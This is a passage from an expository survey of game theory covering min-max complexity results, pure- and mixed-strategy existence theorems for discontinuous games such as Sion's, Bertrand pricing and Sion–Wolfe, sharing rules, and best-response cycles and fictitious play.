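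Their result rules out a fast algorithm only if PPAD contains problems that computers cannot solve quickly, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption for algorithms that learn about the function only by evaluating it and its slopes at chosen points. The number of evaluations they need can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when the required accuracy is modest. For ordinary minimisation, on the order of 1/ε² evaluations are enough to find a point where no small step helps much.

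Min-max optimisation is PPAD-hard even for quadratic functions, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*) and Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*) independently proved in June 2026. Anagnostides and colleagues also showed that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams of two players have opposite aims and teammates randomise independently. By contrast, linear programming quickly solves a finite zero-sum game with one player on each side. No one yet knows how hard the two-team problem is if a fixed, rough level of accuracy is enough.

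The problem can be hard even when each player chooses a single number, as in the pursuit game. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) proved in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that this case is at least as hard as any problem in CLS, the class of problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. They also showed that any deterministic algorithm that relies on evaluations needs at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations in the worst case, so this minimum grows about tenfold for every two additional decimal places of accuracy.

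All these results concern the worst case. The pursuit game has local equilibria that anyone can find immediately, and min-max problems with separate constraints are much easier to solve if the function is concave in the maximising player's choice.

### What the substitutes promise

Cai and colleagues compare the main alternatives for games with non-concave payoffs. The table assumes continuous payoffs and compact, convex choice sets:

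| Solution | What it rules out | Always exists? | Fast to compute in general? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-strategy equilibrium | a gain from any change | no | no, NP-hard even to decide whether one exists |
| Mixed equilibrium | an average gain from any change | yes | no, NP-hard |
| Correlated equilibrium | a gain from ignoring or reinterpreting a shared random signal | yes | no, NP-hard |
| Local equilibrium | a gain from a small step, judged by slopes | yes | no, PPAD-hard |
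| Φ-equilibrium | an average gain from any change on a given list | yes | yes, approximately, for a finite list |

Of the solutions that always exist, a mixed equilibrium gives the strongest guarantee, but it may require infinitely many pure strategies. *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) nevertheless trained GANs by searching for probability distributions over networks, and reported faster training and better images than standard methods that look for a single pair of networks.

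A Φ-equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of choices in which no player can gain on average by making any of the changes in a list Φ. In the pursuit game with c = 0, suppose the players spend a quarter of the time at each of the four points of the best-response cycle. Their average squared distance is 1/2. Neither player could do better by always choosing 0 or always choosing 1, so this distribution is a Φ-equilibrium if Φ contains only those two changes. If Φ also includes always choosing 1/2, the distribution is no longer a Φ-equilibrium, because player 1 could use that change to cut the average squared distance to 1/4. The strength of a Φ-equilibrium therefore depends on which changes Φ includes, and it can describe players who never stop moving.

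Cai and colleagues show that simple learning algorithms quickly reach an approximate Φ-equilibrium for several kinds of small change, even if the list of changes is infinite. The tolerated gain has to be at least on the order of δ², where δ is the largest step allowed. If it is much smaller and the list includes every small change, the problem is NP-hard. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (2024) places two of these local equilibria in a wider family, in which players have no incentive, on average, to shift their choices slightly along the slope of any smooth function.

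Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a proximal equilibrium for GANs, in which the discriminator can adjust after the generator moves, with a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment. They prove that in Wasserstein GANs, the generator closest to the data is part of such an equilibrium. But if the discriminator stays fixed, the generator may still gain by moving.

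## What do the existence theorems require when payoffs jump?

In a discontinuous game, a small change in someone's choice can make a payoff jump, as when a seller cuts its price by a penny and takes all of its rival's customers. The theorems that guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium in such games still require quasi-concave payoffs, but they replace continuity with a weaker condition. Whenever the players are not at an equilibrium, at least one of them must have a better choice that stays better if the others move slightly. The unequal contest and the capacity-limited price game meet this condition, but they lack a pure-strategy equilibrium because a player's payoff has two separate peaks.

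### Sion's game

Reny describes an example that Maurice Sion published in 1958. Two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1. Player 2 pays player 1 one unit if x = 0 and y ≤ 1/2, or if x = 1 and y > 1/2. Otherwise nobody pays.

If player 1 is at 0 and player 2 is at 0.3, player 2 has to pay the unit and does better by moving to 0.7. Player 1 then moves to 1, player 2 goes back to 0.3, and player 1 goes back to 0. There is no pure-strategy equilibrium because, at any pair of choices, player 2 can move to avoid paying if player 1 is winning the unit, and player 1 can move to win it otherwise.

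The choice sets are compact and convex. The payoffs are quasi-concave because, against any y, only one choice earns player 1 anything, and player 2's payoff has at most one step, up or down, as y rises. Only continuity fails, and player 2's payoff at a single point rules out an equilibrium. If player 2 lost nothing at x = 0 and y = 1/2, then player 2 would never lose anything by choosing 1/2, and y = 1/2 would form an equilibrium with any x.

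Sion proved that a zero-sum game with compact, convex choice sets and quasi-concave payoffs has a pure-strategy equilibrium if each player's payoff is lower semicontinuous in the opponent's choice, meaning that it never drops suddenly when the opponent moves slightly. Sion's example fails this condition because a player 1 who stays at 0 wins the unit when y is exactly 1/2 and loses it when y is any higher.

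### Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem

Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin extended the theory to games with any number of players in 1986. Their pure-strategy theorem keeps compact, convex choice sets and quasi-concave payoffs, and adds two conditions:

- **Upper semicontinuity:** if the combinations xⁿ approach x, the limit of uᵢ(xⁿ) is never above uᵢ(x). A payoff may jump up on reaching x, but it may not drop.
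- **A continuous value function:** vᵢ(x₋ᵢ), the highest payoff player i can get against the others' choices x₋ᵢ, changes without jumps.

Under these conditions, the proof for continuous payoffs still works. Suppose tⁿ is a best response to sⁿ, and the two sequences approach t and s. Player i's payoff from tⁿ is vᵢ(sⁿ), which approaches vᵢ(s). By upper semicontinuity, t earns at least vᵢ(s) against s, so t is also a best response. The graph of best responses is therefore closed, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

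Plain Bertrand competition has an equilibrium but fails the test. Suppose two sellers have no costs or capacity limits, and customers want 1 − p units at price p. If both charge 0.40, each sells 0.30 units and earns 0.12. As one seller raises its price towards its rival's 0.40, its profit approaches 0.24, then drops to 0.12 when the prices meet, so its payoff is not upper semicontinuous. Sion's condition fails too, because a seller in a tie loses all its customers if its rival cuts its price slightly. Reny remarks that, for this reason, theorems of this kind tend not to be very useful in economics.

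### One player's loss is another's gain

Leo Simon noticed in 1987 that jumps in economic games usually move customers, votes or prizes from one player to another. He therefore required only that whenever one player's payoff drops at a limit point, another player's rises there. Formally, if xⁿ approaches x, the payoffs u(xⁿ) approach u*, and uᵢ(x) < u*ᵢ for some player i, then uⱼ(x) > u*ⱼ for some player j. Simon called this condition complementary discontinuities, and economists now call it reciprocal upper semicontinuity.

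Bertrand's game has this property. When the two prices meet at 0.40, the profit of the seller that was cheaper falls from 0.24 to 0.12, and the other seller's profit rises from zero to 0.12. The property does not require the gain to be as large as the loss, which matters when the sellers have different costs and so earn different margins on the same customers.

### Payoff security

Sion's condition asks that a player's current choice go on working when the others move slightly. Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, let the player switch to a different choice. A player can secure a payoff α at x if some choice z gives

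uᵢ(z, x′₋ᵢ) ≥ α

for all x′₋ᵢ close enough to x₋ᵢ. A game is payoff secure if, at every combination of choices, each player can secure their current payoff or an amount as close to it as we like.

Bertrand's game is payoff secure because a seller that earns 0.12 in a tie at 0.40 can switch to 0.39 and earn 0.238 as long as its rival stays above 0.39, and a seller making a loss can secure zero by charging its unit cost.

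A game with compact, convex choice sets and quasi-concave payoffs has a pure-strategy equilibrium if it is payoff secure and reciprocally upper semicontinuous. Neither property is enough alone. Sion's game is reciprocally upper semicontinuous because it is zero-sum, but it is not payoff secure. Player 1 wins the unit at x = 0 and y = 1/2, but no single choice of x wins against every y close to 1/2.

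*On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) gives an example with the opposite fault. The game is payoff secure, but one player's payoff can drop without anyone gaining. Its best responses also cycle. If player 1 chooses a number above 1/2, player 2 does the same. Player 1 then switches to 0, player 2 follows, and player 1 goes back above 1/2.

### Better-reply security

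Some important games have an equilibrium without meeting Simon's condition. Reny's example is an auction in which the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each of two bidders knows only their own value for the object, which is equally likely to be any amount from 1 to 3. Suppose both bid 1 − 1/n if their value is 2 or less, and 1 if it is higher. As n grows, each bidder's expected payoff approaches 5/8. In the limit both always bid 1, so every auction is a tie and both expected payoffs drop together to 1/2.

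A bidder who always bids 9/8 instead can secure 3/4, which is more than either the 1/2 at the limit or the 5/8 on the way there. Reny built his main condition on this kind of comparison. A game is better-reply secure if, whenever x is not an equilibrium and u* is the limit of u(xⁿ) for some sequence xⁿ approaching x, there are a player i, a choice z and a number ε > 0 such that

uᵢ(z, x′₋ᵢ) ≥ u*ᵢ + ε

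for all x′₋ᵢ close enough to x₋ᵢ. With compact, convex choice sets and quasi-concave payoffs, this guarantees a pure-strategy equilibrium. Payoff security and reciprocal upper semicontinuity together imply it.

In Bertrand's game, prices can approach a tie at 0.40 in three ways. The sellers may stay tied and earn 0.12 each, or either one may charge slightly less and earn 0.24 while the other earns nothing. In each case, at least one seller earns no more than 0.12 and could secure 0.238 by charging 0.39. The definition allows this seller to differ from case to case.

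Sion's game fails the test at any x when player 2 is at 1/2. At x = 0.3, for example, both payoffs are zero. Player 1 could win the unit by moving to 0 but would lose it again if y rose slightly, so player 1 cannot secure anything above zero. Player 2 cannot do better than zero.

### Why the theorems work

Proofs of nearly all these results share a method, which Reny summarises. A better reply is a choice that gives a player more than their current one, given what the others are doing. The argument assumes that there is no equilibrium and derives a contradiction:

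1. At every combination of choices, some player has a better reply, and it still works throughout a small neighbourhood of that combination.
2. Because the choice sets are compact, a finite number of these neighbourhoods cover all the combinations.
3. Where neighbourhoods overlap, we can average their replies with weights that change continuously. This produces a continuous rule that assigns new choices to every combination, and at least one player's new choice is always a better reply.
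4. By a fixed-point theorem, the rule sends some combination x* to itself. One player's choice at x* is then a strictly better reply than itself, which is impossible.

Quasi-concavity matters in step 3 because it ensures that an average of better replies is also a better reply. This property fails in the pursuit game with c = 0, where player 2's best responses to 1/2 are 0 and 1, but their average, 1/2, is player 2's worst choice. Step 3 also requires care because the player who has a better reply may differ between neighbouring regions.

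### What later theorems relax

Reny's 1999 theorem requires a player to secure the better payoff with a single choice. *Games with Discontinuous Payoffs* (McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky, 2009) allows a finite number of choices, each of which works on a closed part of the neighbourhood. Sion's game shows why the parts must be closed. Player 1 wins by choosing 0 when y ≤ 1/2 and 1 when y > 1/2, so two choices cover every case. But the values above 1/2 do not form a closed set near 1/2, and adding 1/2 would include a point where choosing 1 wins nothing.

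McLennan and colleagues also weaken quasi-concavity. Their condition takes all the choices that would give a player some target payoff and fills in the gaps between them. At every combination near one that is not an equilibrium, some player's current choice must lie outside the filled-in set. In their most general version, the analyst may also ignore some of a player's choices, such as shutting down in a market with fixed costs, in some regions. A game satisfies that version exactly when it has an equilibrium. But the proof that every game with an equilibrium satisfies it restricts each player to their equilibrium choice, so the method helps only when someone can find suitable restrictions without already knowing the equilibrium.

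Barelli and Meneghel went further in 2013 by letting a player's securing choice vary with the other players' choices, so that a player can use infinitely many securing choices. Reny found a gap in their proof in 2016 and showed how an extra convexity assumption closes it. His article also restates the theorems in terms of how players rank outcomes. Earlier conditions could hold for one way of measuring payoffs and fail for another, even though the equilibria were the same.

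Nessah and Tian took a different approach in 2008, requiring only that one player have a single choice that improves on the current one at every nearby combination of choices. The player does not have to secure any particular payoff. Bertrand's game does not meet this condition, because when prices are almost tied, only the higher-priced seller may gain from a given price cut. Reny's 2020 condition covers both approaches, and Crettez and colleagues show that their weaker version strictly generalises most of the main theorems since 1999.

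Suppose that around every combination of choices that is not an equilibrium, we can fix one alternative choice for each player so that, at every nearby combination, at least one player would gain by switching to theirs. Reny and Pavlo Prokopovych found a game that meets this condition and has quasi-concave payoffs but no equilibrium. Prokopovych proved that such games do have an equilibrium when there are two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1.

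### The contest and the capacity-limited price game

In the unequal Tullock contest, payoffs jump only when neither firm spends anything. If only the strong firm spends, and it spends a tiny amount, it wins a licence worth 1 almost for free. When its spending reaches zero, its payoff drops to 1/2, but the weak firm's rises from 0 to ω/2, so Simon's condition holds. Near this point, either firm can secure almost the full value of the licence by spending a little, so the contest is also payoff secure.

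When r is at most 1, the payoffs are quasi-concave as well, and Reny's theorem guarantees a pure-strategy equilibrium for any gap in stakes. At r = 1.5 and ω = 0.5, only quasi-concavity fails, because the weak firm's payoff dips between quitting and competing. Removing the jump by requiring each firm to spend at least 0.001 would not help. Payoffs would be continuous everywhere, but the weak firm would still drop to the minimum and the strong firm would still cut its spending.

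The capacity-limited price game follows the same pattern. At a tie, customers move from one seller to the other, so one seller's loss equals the other's gain. Either seller can protect its profit with a slightly lower price. The problem is the large seller's profit, which has two peaks. If the capacities are 0.5 and 0.1 and the small seller charges 0.42, the large seller earns almost 0.210 just below that price, 0.202 just above it and 0.2025 at 0.45. In plain Bertrand competition, a seller with the higher price has no customers, so its profit has no second peak.

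### Mixed strategies remove the dips

Nash's theorem for finite games and Glicksberg's for continuous payoffs both allow dips, because players can randomise. Jumps are then the only remaining obstacle. Dasgupta and Maskin provided the first widely used theorem for games with jumps. Their mixed-strategy theorem makes three assumptions about payoffs:

- **Small random changes cost little.** A player can replace any choice with a random one very close to it and lose almost nothing.
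- **Jumps lie on a few lines.** They occur only where choices stand in a fixed relation, such as two equal prices.
- **The sum does not drop.** The total of all the players' payoffs is upper semicontinuous.

The first two assumptions make the game payoff secure once players can randomise. A player who varies a price slightly at random has no chance of an exact tie, so a small move by a rival cannot make the average payoff jump. The third assumption implies Simon's condition.

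Dasgupta and Maskin applied the theorem to the capacity-limited price game, among others. *The Existence of Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in a Price-Setting Oligopoly with Convex Costs* (Dixon, 1984) extended that application to industries of identical firms with convex costs.

In the contest, whether the third assumption holds depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. When the strong firm's tiny spending reaches zero, total payoffs drop from 1 to (1 + ω)/2. But dividing all the weak firm's payoffs by ω changes none of its best responses, and the total then gives both firms' winning chances equal weight. Those chances always add up to 1, so the total does not jump, and the theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium for every r and every gap in stakes.

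Reny gives a very short proof of a more general result. Suppose that near any mixed combination that is not an equilibrium, a finite list of strategies always contains a profitable deviation for someone. If there were no equilibrium, compactness would let us combine finitely many of these lists into one that contains a profitable deviation from every mixed combination. But by Nash's theorem, the finite game in which players can use only the strategies on that list has an equilibrium. No strategy on the list is a profitable deviation from that equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

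Such conditions can be hard to check because they involve small changes in whole probability distributions. Monteiro and Page (2007) found a test that uses only pure strategies. For each choice, a player needs a single replacement that does nearly as well against everything the others might choose, even after they move slightly. Carmona points out that a game published by Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe in 1957 proves that ordinary payoff security is not enough.

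### Sion and Wolfe's game

This game has no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, explain that it describes a fight over two battlefields in which one side has a head start. An attacker and a defender each have one unit of force to divide. The attacker sends x to the first battlefield and the defender sends y. On the second, the defender also has an extra half unit already in place. The attacker needs to be stronger on only one of them, and the defender pays the attacker

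- 1 if y < x, when the attacker wins the first battlefield, or if y > x + 1/2, when the attacker wins the second;
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2, when one battlefield is a tie;
- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2, when the defender holds both.

If the attacker chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, its average payoff is 2/3 against y = 0 and 1/3 against every other y, so it can guarantee an average of 1/3. If the defender chooses 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7, the attacker's average payoff is at most 3/7.

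The attacker cannot guarantee more than 1/3. Let F be the probability that the attacker chooses a number below 1/2. A defender who chooses 1 loses at most F on average. A defender who chooses a number just below 1/2, close enough to exceed almost all of the attacker's choices below 1/2, loses about 1 − 2F on average. F and 1 − 2F cannot both be above 1/3.

The defender also cannot keep the average below 3/7. An attacker who knows the defender's mixed strategy can choose 0 with probability 2/7, 1 with probability 4/7, and a number just below 1/2 with probability 1/7. If that last number is above almost all of the defender's choices below 1/2, the attacker earns at least 3/7, or as close to it as they like.

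Each side wants to be below 1/2 but closer to it than the other, and either side can do this if it knows the other's mixed strategy. A zero-sum game has an equilibrium only if the highest average payoff the attacker can guarantee equals the lowest average to which the defender can hold the attacker. Here the two differ by 2/21. At any pair of mixed strategies, at least one side could therefore gain about 1/21 or more by changing strategy, so the game does not have even a close approximate equilibrium.

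The game meets two of Dasgupta and Maskin's three assumptions, because its payoffs jump only on two lines and always add up to zero. It fails the third because a small random change in a player's strategy can lower that player's payoff sharply. When the attacker is at 1, a defender at 1 ties but would lose anywhere slightly below.

The example is also fragile. The game has an equilibrium with an average payment of 1/3 if the defender's head start is slightly more than 1/2, and one with an average payment of 1/2 if it is between 1/3 and 1/2. *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game* (Boudreau and Schwartz, 2019) restores an equilibrium by changing one payoff. If an attacker at 1 ties with a defender at 0, both sides can choose 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, and neither can gain by deviating.

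Dasgupta and Maskin's proof approximates a game by finer and finer finite grids, but this method fails here because the equilibrium payment does not converge as the grid gets finer. When Aspect and Ewerhart restrict both sides to multiples of 1/n, the payment is 2/5 for even n of at least 4 and 3/7 for odd n of at least 5. With an odd n, no two grid points lie exactly 1/2 apart, so the second kind of tie disappears. Shortening the head start to the nearest grid step restores the tie, but the payment then becomes 1/2, which is outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7.

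Some mathematicians change what counts as a mixed strategy. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive: the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) requires this only for finite sequences. A player can then put probability on choosing a number just below 1/2 without putting any on a particular number. The paper proves that every game with bounded payoffs has a mixed equilibrium of this kind.

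The drawback is that average payoffs may not be well defined. If both sides are as close as possible to 1/2, who wins depends on whose probabilities we average over first. Khan and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by selecting equilibria that are limits of finite approximations. But different approximations of the same game can give different answers, as the grids show.

### Two sellers with unequal costs

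A game can also lack a pure-strategy equilibrium because of how the sellers divide customers at a tie. Suppose customers again want 1 − p units, but one seller has a unit cost of 0.20 and the other 0.40. If their prices are equal, they split the sales equally.

If the lowest price is above 0.40, at least one seller can gain by undercutting. If it is below 0.40, the higher-cost producer will not want to sell, so the lower-cost producer can gain by raising its price slightly. That leaves a lowest price of exactly 0.40. If only one seller charges 0.40, the lower-cost producer either raises its price or undercuts. If both do, the lower-cost producer earns 0.06. It would earn 0.116 at 0.39 and 0.1196 at 0.399, and its profit approaches 0.12 as its price rises towards 0.40. However little it undercuts, it could earn more by undercutting less, so it has no best response.

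This point fails Simon's condition. When the cheaper producer's price reaches 0.40, its profit drops from almost 0.12 to 0.06, but its rival gains nothing because the rival sells at cost. With equal costs the problem does not arise, because neither seller has a profit to lose when both charge their common cost.

Blume (2003), in *Bertrand without fudge*, found a semi-mixed equilibrium. The cheaper producer charges exactly 0.40, and its rival picks a price at random between 0.40 and 0.40 + h, with every price in that range equally likely. An exact tie then has probability zero, so the cheaper producer serves the whole market and earns 0.12. If it charged p in that range, it would earn

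(p − 0.2)(1 − p)(1 − (p − 0.4)/h).

With h = 0.1, it would earn 0.1115 at 0.41 and 0.069 at 0.45. In this example, it stays at 0.40 for any h below 0.3. The rival earns zero at every price it uses and could only lose money by charging less than its cost.

The same construction supports lower prices, such as 0.35, if the rival randomises just above that level. The rival would then be offering to sell at a loss, which it would avoid only because nobody buys from it. Charging more would never be worse for the rival and could be better, so its strategy is weakly dominated. Kartik (2010), in *A Note on Undominated Bertrand Equilibria*, proved that without such strategies the only possible outcome is that the lower-cost producer serves the whole market at a price equal to the rival's cost. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) cites a similar result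 by Jann and Schottmüller, that the higher-cost producer's expected profit is zero even if the sellers can coordinate through a correlated equilibrium.

Blume argues that unequal costs produce a more convincing outcome than equal costs, even though they remove the pure-strategy equilibrium. With equal costs, each seller charges its own cost in equilibrium and can never make a profit at that price, so both use weakly dominated strategies.

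### Approximate equilibria and sharing rules

Textbooks often deal with unequal costs by allowing only prices in whole pennies, accepting an approximate equilibrium, or giving all sales to the lower-cost producer when prices tie. Blume calls these fudges and considers them unnecessary here. They are more useful in other games, which may have no equally simple mixed equilibrium.

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own choice. If the cheaper producer charges 0.399 and its rival charges 0.40, the cheaper producer could gain at most about 0.0004 and the rival nothing. Smaller undercuts make the possible gain as small as we like. Reny and Prokopovych independently proved that such equilibria exist for every ε > 0 if a game has compact, convex choice sets, quasi-concave payoffs, payoff security and continuous value functions. The price game with unequal costs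 meets these conditions.

Carmona shows that if payoffs take only finitely many values, a game without a pure-strategy equilibrium also has no pure-strategy ε-equilibrium for small ε. Any profitable move in such a game gains at least the smallest gap between two payoffs. In Sion's game that gap is 1, so the game has no pure-strategy ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

Simon and William Zame proposed in 1990 that the division of customers at a tie should be part of the solution. Customers who face two equal prices do not care where they buy, so the theory does not require them to split equally. If they all choose the seller with the lower production cost, both sellers charging 0.40 is a pure-strategy equilibrium. Simon and Zame proved that, under mild technical conditions, every game with compact choice sets has a mixed equilibrium for some assignment of payoffs at the jumps.

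*On the existence of approximate equilibria and sharing rule solutions* (Bich and Laraki, 2017) gives an example set on a highway from 0 to 4, with California below 3 and Oregon above. A Californian psychologist can set up anywhere from 0 to 3 and an Oregonian anywhere from 3 to 4, and clients go to the nearer one. If both are at the border, they get 2 units of highway each. The Californian would rather be slightly further south and get almost 3, but from there can always gain by moving closer to the border. If each psychologist instead gets the clients from their own state at a tie, both stay at the border, where the Californian gets 3 units and the Oregonian gets 1.

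A sharing rule can also represent a later stage that the model leaves out. Maskin and Riley studied auctions in which tied high bidders enter a second auction. Each does best there by bidding what the object is worth to them, so the tied bidder who values it most wins. But the method changes the game, and Aspect and Ewerhart object that the result is not a solution to the original one. Khan and colleagues add that players in a sharing-rule equilibrium may use strictly dominated strategies, which are always worse than some alternative.

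Bich and Laraki proved that changing the payoffs at the jumps can always produce a pure-strategy equilibrium if the choice sets are compact and convex and the payoffs are quasi-concave. Sion's game needs only one change, at x = 0 and y = 1/2. In the contest at r = 1.5 and ω = 0.5, no change at the jump would work. If neither firm spent anything, at least one would get less than the whole licence under any division, and it could win the licence outright with a tiny effort. In the capacity-limited price game, both sellers already sell everything they can at the candidate price, so the sales can't be divided differently, and the large seller still wants to charge more.

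## What patterns do the oscillations take, and do real players show them?

Players who keep adjusting can circle an equilibrium, or they can cycle because the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. In the first case, gentler or better-timed adjustments can make them settle. In the second, their moves form loops, chases or slow drifts that end in a sudden reset. People in laboratories, advertisers in auctions and pricing software have all produced such patterns, though they usually followed their best responses only loosely.

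### Swings around an existing equilibrium

Suppose two players take turns best-responding, and each player's best response is a linear function of the other's choice. Player 1 lowers its choice by s₁ for each unit player 2 adds, and player 2 lowers its choice by s₂ for each unit player 1 adds. If player 1 starts a distance d above its equilibrium choice, player 2 moves to s₂d below its own, and player 1 then moves to s₁s₂d above. Each round multiplies the distance by s₁s₂, so the players approach the equilibrium only if s₁s₂ is below 1.

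Whether the players converge to equilibrium depends only on the product of their slopes, so a player who responds weakly can offset one who responds strongly. With s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 0.2, the product is 0.6. If player 2 starts 1 above its equilibrium choice, player 1 moves to 3 below its own, player 2 to 0.6 above, player 1 to 1.8 below and player 2 to 0.36 above. If both players had a slope of 1.6, the average of 3 and 0.2, their distance from equilibrium would be multiplied by 2.56 each round.

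The sluggish player may still respond too strongly for the oscillations to die out, though. In the contest that spiralled outwards at r = 1, the slopes of the strong and weak firms' responses at the equilibrium are 4.5 and −0.45, so their product is about 2 in absolute value.

Whether players visibly oscillate also depends on the direction of their responses and the timing of their moves. In the table, continuous updating means that both players move all the time, at a speed proportional to their distance from their best response:

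| Updating | Both responses fall | One rises, the other falls |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | each player moves in one direction, towards the equilibrium if s₁s₂ < 1 | each player overshoots every time; the swings shrink if s₁s₂ < 1 |
| Simultaneous | players who start too high together swing from side to side; the swings shrink if s₁s₂ < 1 | play circles the equilibrium every four rounds; the circles shrink if s₁s₂ < 1 |
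| Continuous | no repeated swings; play approaches the equilibrium if s₁s₂ < 1 | play spirals inwards, whatever the slopes |

Suppose each player's best response falls as the other's choice rises, s₁s₂ is above 1, and the choices have limits. Players who take turns then move away from the equilibrium until they reach a different one, often one in which a player is at a limit. They oscillate indefinitely only if they move at the same time.

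### More firms, larger swings

In 1960, R. D. Theocharis showed that simultaneous adjustment can fail in quantity competition just because there are too many firms. Suppose n identical firms have no costs and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm's best response is (1 − R)/2, where R is its rivals' total output, and in equilibrium each firm produces 1/(n + 1). If every firm produces d more than this, each firm's rivals together produce (n − 1)d too much, so each firm's next output is (n − 1)d/2 too low.

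With two firms, each firm's distance from the equilibrium output halves every round. If they start at zero, each produces 0.5, then 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, approaching the equilibrium of 1/3. With three firms, the distance stays the same, and firms that start at zero alternate between 0.5 and 0 forever. With four, the distance grows by half each round. Firms that start at 0.21, just above the equilibrium of 0.2, then produce 0.185, 0.2225, 0.166 and 0.251, and end up alternating between 0 and 0.5.

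All these firms are equal, and the equilibrium exists throughout. Their game also has a potential, so they would reach the equilibrium if they took turns. They would also reach it with simultaneous moves if each firm moved less than 4/(n + 1) of the way to its best response. That limit is 80% for four firms and 40% for nine.

### Loops, chases and resets

When a game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, the shape of the cycle depends on how far a player's best response is from their current choice. In the inspection game, each player has only two options, so every change is a switch to the opposite choice, and play repeats a cycle of four steps.

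A chase arises when one player wants to be where the other is and the other wants to be somewhere else. The favoured candidate follows the underdog, and in the pursuit game player 1 follows player 2 from one end of the line to the other. Both players make large moves because the escaping player has no reason to move only a short distance.

Prices follow a different pattern because a seller that undercuts its rival gains almost nothing by cutting further than it must. Its best response is to lower its price slightly each time, until resetting to a much higher price becomes more profitable. In the unequal contest, the directions are reversed, so the firms raise their spending several times and then the weak one quits. If the graph of player 1's composite response runs close to the diagonal, each round changes player 1's choice only slightly, and the graph's downward jump produces the reset.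 In the pursuit game, the composite response moves player 1 from 0 to 1 and back, so there is no slow phase.

The length of the slow phase depends on the smallest step players can take. The two sellers with capacities of 0.5 and 0.1 completed their cycle in six moves when prices were multiples of 0.01. With steps of 0.001, they would make more than 40 small cuts before each reset, over almost the same range of prices.

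### When continuous movement hides the conflict

The inspection game and the pursuit game each follow the same loop whether players move in turn or together, but continuous updating changes the outcome. In the pursuit game with c = 0, suppose player 1 moves towards y and player 2 moves towards whichever end is further from player 1, each at a speed equal to the remaining distance. Then |x − 1/2| + (y − 1/2)² always decreases, so both players spiral in to the middle of the line.

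Yet the middle is the worst place for player 2, who would gain by jumping to either end. The players settle there, although it is not an equilibrium, because player 2 can only move gradually towards an end, and player 1 crosses the middle before player 2 arrives. The same calculation makes more sense if y is the share of a large population that stands at 1 while the rest stand at 0. The resting point is then the semi-mixed equilibrium, in which half the population is at each end.

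The inspection game behaves in the same way if there are many workers and employers, and a small fraction of them switch to a best response at each moment. The shares of shirkers and inspectors spiral in to the mixed equilibrium of one third each. A steady average can therefore come from people who never randomise.

### Averages over a cycle

When players keep cycling, their average behaviour may be far from the mixed equilibrium. In the inspection game's four-step cycle, the worker shirks half the time, compared with one third in equilibrium. He earns 1.75 on average, compared with 2 in equilibrium, and the employer loses 0.25 on average instead of earning 1/3. In equilibrium the rate of shirking depends on the cost of inspection, but in the cycle it stays at one half as long as inspection and effort each cost less than the wage.

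The other cycles already traced in this way differ from their equilibria by similar amounts, if every move takes equally long:

| Game | Average | Over the cycle | In equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, h = 1 | worker shirks | 50% | 33% |
| Election with three equally likely positions | underdog takes the centre | 50% | 20% |
| Prices, capacities 0.5 and 0.1 | large seller charges 0.45 | 33% | 80% |
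| Contest, r = 1.5 and ω = 0.5 | total spending | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Some averages are nearly the same over the cycle as in equilibrium. The underdog wins 25% of elections over the cycle and 27% in equilibrium, even though both candidates take quite different positions in the two cases. An average that matches the equilibrium prediction is therefore weak evidence that players have reached equilibrium.

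### Responding to the whole past

A player who best-responds to the latest move ignores everything before it. In fictitious play, an alternative George Brown proposed around 1950, each player tracks how often the opponent has made each choice and plays a best response to those frequencies. Brown meant it as a way to compute equilibria, but economists have also used it as a model of learning.

In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) studied fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's past choices. She proved that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the average payoff a player could guarantee by mixing choices in the proportions used so far approaches the value of the game. The theorem holds whether players update simultaneously or alternately, though Robinson noted that alternating seemed faster in numerical examples.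 The proof builds up from smaller games. If some option is never a best response over a long stretch of play, the players are in effect playing a smaller game for which the theorem already holds. Otherwise, every option is a best response at some point, which keeps the options' total payoffs close together.

In matching pennies, the players never stop switching between heads and tails, but the frequencies of their choices settle at one half. Suppose both players start with heads and stick with their last choice when they are indifferent. The player who wants to differ switches to tails after one round, the other follows two rounds later, and the first six runs between switches last 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 rounds. After 100 runs, the latest run makes up only 2% of the history, so it can barely change the frequencies.

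Fictitious play can converge extremely slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds, so four times as many rounds would halve it. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found zero-sum games with n choices per player in which the error may shrink only as fast as t^(−1/n), depending on how players break ties. With ten choices, halving the error could take about a thousand times as many rounds.

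### Shapley's game

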